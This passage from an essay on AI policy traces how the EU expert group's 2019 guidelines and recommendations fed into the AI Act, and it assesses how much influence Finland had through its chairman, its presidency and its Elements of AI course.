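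That left Ala-Pietilä to judge what everyone could accept. With a deadline approaching, a chairman can usually get a disputed phrase dropped more easily than he can win 52 people over to it. He was therefore better placed to remove things from the guidelines than to add them, and the intervention Metzinger describes was a deletion. A Finnish idea could still have got into the text if nobody objected, but it would then be very hard to tell apart from what the other members already wanted.

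## From the guidelines to the AI Act

The expert group wrote its second report, the policy and investment recommendations of 26 June 2019, for the governments that could regulate AI. The law firm Covington wrote in *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (Inside Privacy, 2019) that this report and the guidelines together gave a good idea of how the EU might regulate AI. Less than two years later, the Commission proposed a law that would turn several of the guidelines' seven requirements into legal duties.

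### The recommendations of June 2019

Most of the group's 33 recommendations were about growth. The group wanted companies to use more AI and governments to spend more on research and training. But it also asked policymakers to consider compulsory rules for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. These rules might require developers to carry out a trustworthy AI assessment, make their systems traceable and auditable, and accept oversight before putting them into use.

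The group hedged this request. According to Ní Cheallacháin's *An EU Approach to AI* (2019), it preferred principles to "prescriptive regulation", which it feared would stifle innovation. It also suggested "risk classes", so that the strictest rules would apply to the most dangerous uses. Because the group asked the Commission only to consider rules, the Commission was free to reject them. Still, a group with so many members from industry was now willing to discuss compulsory rules.

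Critics thought the balance was wrong. Access Now, the digital rights organisation where expert group member Fanny Hidvegi worked, complained in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the group's overriding aim was to get as much AI as possible into use as soon as possible. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, objected that the group had failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind the modern information economy.

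### The self-assessment list and the White Paper

More than 350 stakeholders helped test the assessment list from the guidelines. In July 2020 the group published the final version as a document and a prototype web tool. It remained a self-assessment, so no outsider checked the developers' answers.

By then the Commission was already planning a law. Its White Paper of 19 February 2020 set out options for regulating AI and proposed compulsory checks on high-risk systems before they went on sale. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, both philosophers in the expert group, called this the White Paper's strongest proposal, arguing that developers should build ethics in from the start. They were much less happy with the rest of the White Paper.

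Their main objection was that the Commission wanted these checks only in "high-risk sectors". A successful application easily spreads from one sector to another, so a harmful system could enter Europe because nobody had clearly labelled it high-risk. They suspected the Commission of wanting to be strict with health and transport while leaving the private sector alone. They also complained that it had left out autonomous weapons and ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university.

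The procedure annoyed them too. By their account, the Commission took no direct input from the expert group, did not wait for its final results, and did not even send its members the paper, so they had to read about it in the press. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

The European Commission describes the group's work as "central" to its approach and lists the White Paper among the initiatives that used the recommendations. Both accounts could be true, since officials can use a group's texts without consulting its members. But if the two philosophers are right, Ala-Pietilä's post gave him no formal say in the White Paper, though he may have had some influence through informal contacts with the Commission.

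### The seven requirements in the Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nine months after the expert group's mandate ended. In its impact assessment, it traced the preparatory work back to the group's creation in 2018. The Commission had also moved away from the approach Metzinger and Coeckelbergh disliked most, and now classified systems mainly by their intended use.

Lawmakers credited the guidelines in *Recital 27* of the final 2024 Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A recital explains the reasons for a law but creates no duties. In this one, lawmakers call the seven requirements "non-binding ethical principles" and briefly define each. They want developers to apply the principles where possible and to use them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. If the guidelines appeared nowhere else in the Act, the seven requirements would still be as voluntary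 as they were in 2019.

The binding rules for high-risk systems are better evidence of influence. The Finnish Government's *Valtioneuvoston kirjelmä eduskunnalle komission ehdotuksesta Euroopan parlamentin ja neuvoston asetukseksi* (2021), a letter informing the Finnish parliament about the proposal, summarises these rules, and they overlap with most of the guidelines:

| Requirement in the guidelines | Closest duty for high-risk systems in the 2021 proposal |
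|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can supervise the system and interrupt it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; risk management throughout the system's life |
| Privacy and data governance | Relevant, representative, complete and error-free data |
| Transparency | Clear instructions, and results that users can interpret |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No separate duty, but the data rules should reduce discrimination |
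| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Accountability | Technical documentation and automatic logs |

The final Act has the same structure, although lawmakers softened some of the wording. For example, data must now be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". Societal and environmental well-being, the hardest of the seven requirements to check on a single product, remained a matter for voluntary codes.

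Despite the overlap, some of the duties may have come from EU product-safety law rather than the guidelines. That law had long required manufacturers to document their products and show that they met the rules before selling them, and the Commission applied the same method to AI.

### Human oversight from 2019 to Article 14

The April 2019 guidelines included human oversight in the first of their seven requirements. The experts described several degrees of oversight, from a person who can intervene in every decision to one who decides only when and how to use the system. In the assessment list, they asked developers whether they had provided a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. Because the guidelines were not binding, a company with software that ranks job applicants could answer no and still sell it.

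Under the 2021 proposal, recruitment software would count as high-risk. According to the Finnish Government's summary, the company developing it would have to design it so that people could supervise it. The supervisor would need the right skills and would have to be able to interrupt the system safely and immediately. They could also ignore, correct or reverse its results. For example, a recruiter who thought the software had wrongly rejected an applicant could put that person back on the shortlist.

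Article 14 of the final Act makes human oversight a legal duty and mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Supervisors must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The legal duty in Article 14 is much stronger than the voluntary requirement, but it applies only to high-risk systems, whereas the experts wanted some form of human oversight for AI in general. The stop button is one of the closest matches between the guidelines and the Act, so it is good evidence that the experts influenced the law. It is not evidence of Finnish influence, because the experts based human oversight on the principle of autonomy, which did not come from Finland.

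### The red lines that came back

Lawmakers later dealt in different ways with the uses of AI that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted the guidelines to rule out.

In June 2019, the expert group called for a ban on the mass-scale scoring of citizens. Two years later, the Commission proposed one for public authorities, and lawmakers extended it to private companies in Article 5 of the final Act.

The ban on face recognition came back only in part. Article 5 bans the police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, except for purposes such as searching for missing children, preventing a terrorist attack or locating people suspected of serious crimes. It also bans the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases.

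The AI Act allows AI that could be mistaken for a person, but providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, as the experts had recommended in June 2019. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

Lawmakers therefore adopted more of Metzinger's list than his fellow experts did. Removing the term "red lines" from the guidelines may have delayed discussion of bans, but it did not keep them out of the law.

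### Finnish ideas in the recommendations

The June 2019 recommendations resemble the Finnish programme more closely than the guidelines do. According to Inside Privacy, the experts recommended public-private partnerships for individual sectors, business incubators, and the reuse of data of general public interest. The partnerships and incubators are close to models that Ala-Pietilä's steering group offered Europe in 2017. Access Now criticised the push for wider use of AI, which had also been the Finnish programme's main goal.

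Ala-Pietilä could easily have brought these ideas with him. But they are also standard tools of industrial policy, and the Commission had made investment the first pillar of its AI strategy two months before he became chairman.

A more specific candidate is Elements of AI, a free online course for beginners by the University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) lists support for elementary AI courses for all EU citizens among the experts' recommendations. Finland already had such a course, and European Science-Media Hub's *#Tekoälyaika* presents it under the national AI programme's name.

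On 10 December 2019, less than six months after the recommendations came out, Finland announced that it would offer the course to the whole EU. The University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI online course expand throughout European Union* (2019) values the initiative at over €1.5 million. The Commission had the course translated into the EU's official languages, and the aim was to train 1% of EU citizens, or about 4.5 million people. Take-up varied widely. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans* reports that Finland had the highest participation, at more than 2% of its population, followed by Croatia at almost 1%.

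The experts probably knew about Elements of AI, since their chairman also led Finland's AI programme, and the course is the most likely Finnish idea in either of their first two reports. However, the Commission had already called for better digital skills, and an AI course for the public is a fairly obvious way to provide them. The Finnish government also gave the course to Europe directly, so it did not need the expert group to export it. The course teaches people what AI is, so it has little bearing on what the law allows.

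### The presidency and the negotiations

From July to December 2019, Finland held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. Finland could not use the presidency to influence negotiations on the AI Act because there was no proposal yet. Even the White Paper came out seven weeks after the presidency ended.

AI was on the Finnish Presidency's agenda, but data came first. Agence Europe's *Data and artificial intelligence will be priorities of Finnish Presidency* describes AI as central to the country's digital programme, and Statewatch's *EU Finnish Presidency agenda highlights digitisation, new technologies and artificial intelligence* lists Council items on AI in justice and education. In the Council of the European Union's *Work programme of the incoming Presidency* (2019), which covered telecoms and digital policy, however, Finland called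 for a "trusted and human centric data economy" and mentioned AI only in connection with the reuse of data.

In November, Finland held a data economy conference in Helsinki and published six guiding principles there: access, share, act, trust, innovate and learn. According to the Council of the European Union's *High-Level Conference on the Data Economy in Helsinki, 25-26 November 2019* (2019), these were meant as input for EU data policy. The presidency was therefore promoting its own ethical approach, but this approach concerned data and came seven months after the guidelines.

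Finland took a clearer position on AI law in October 2020, when it joined Denmark and twelve other member states in the paper *Innovative and trustworthy AI*. They asked the Commission not to classify too many systems as high-risk and supported "soft law", such as self-regulation and voluntary labels. This was close to the approach of the Finnish AI ethics challenge. The Commission went ahead with binding rules but limited the strictest ones to certain uses.

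Mika Lintilä, still the minister of economic affairs, signed the government's letter on the proposal in May 2021. The letter's background section mentions the expert group and its two reports but does not claim that Finland contributed to them. The government says Finland's policy is to strengthen the EU's digital market and competitiveness, and to promote AI rules that are ethically, economically and socially sustainable. Its position, as stated in the Finnish Parliament's *Valiokunnan lausunto HaVL 25/2021 vp* (2021), begins with global competition between companies and economic regions. Finland's priorities had changed little since 2017, but stating them does not prove that it won any changes to the law.

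### What the programme achieved at home

*Comparison of AI policies and programmes in Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden* (2023), by the Finnish, Swedish and Dutch research institutes VTT, RISE and TNO, credits the Finnish programme with making decision-makers in government and business pay attention to AI. The programme also gave some justification for a €235 million funding programme, whose participating companies increased their exports 2.5-fold. But the report calls the direct impact of Finland's national AI programmes "very limited". They had no mandate to steer public authorities, no budget for carrying out their recommendations, and no system for following up on them.

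The researchers relied heavily on interviews with six people, five of whom had contributed to Finland's AI programmes. VTT's own head had sat on the first programme's steering group. If anything, these connections would probably have made the verdict kinder, so the criticism is fairly credible.

AuroraAI, the project through which the public sector was supposed to apply ethical principles, failed to produce successful pilot cases despite a budget of about €11 million, according to VTT, RISE and TNO. Its own ethics group also criticised it harshly. Sweden's AI policy had no dedicated resources either, but the Netherlands did more to involve civil society and gave its investment programme over €200 million.

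The comparison is about domestic effects, and a programme with no budget can still influence Brussels through a well-placed chairman. But Finland seems to have thought it needed more influence there. Its next programme, Artificial Intelligence 4.0, began in 2020, and one of its interim goals was for the country to become "increasingly influential" in EU strategies on AI, data and industry. The three goals in the final report did not include this one.

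### The law in late 2026

Many of the Act's most important duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment, has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review that month, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The company with the recruitment software will therefore not have to comply with Article 14 until more than eight years after the experts published their guidelines. The original bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025.

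Finland's laws for enforcing the Act took effect on 1 January 2026. MLex's *New powers for Finnish data watchdog as EU's AI Act takes effect* (2026) reports that 15 regulators enforce the Act, including the data protection ombudsman, and that the transport and communications agency Traficom coordinates them. Traficom's *More transparency now required when AI is used* (2026) explains that the agency is also the main supervisor of the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, a duty that has applied since 2 August. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment is preparing a second set of national rules, and the law firm Hannes Snellman expected the government to publish its proposal in October 2026.
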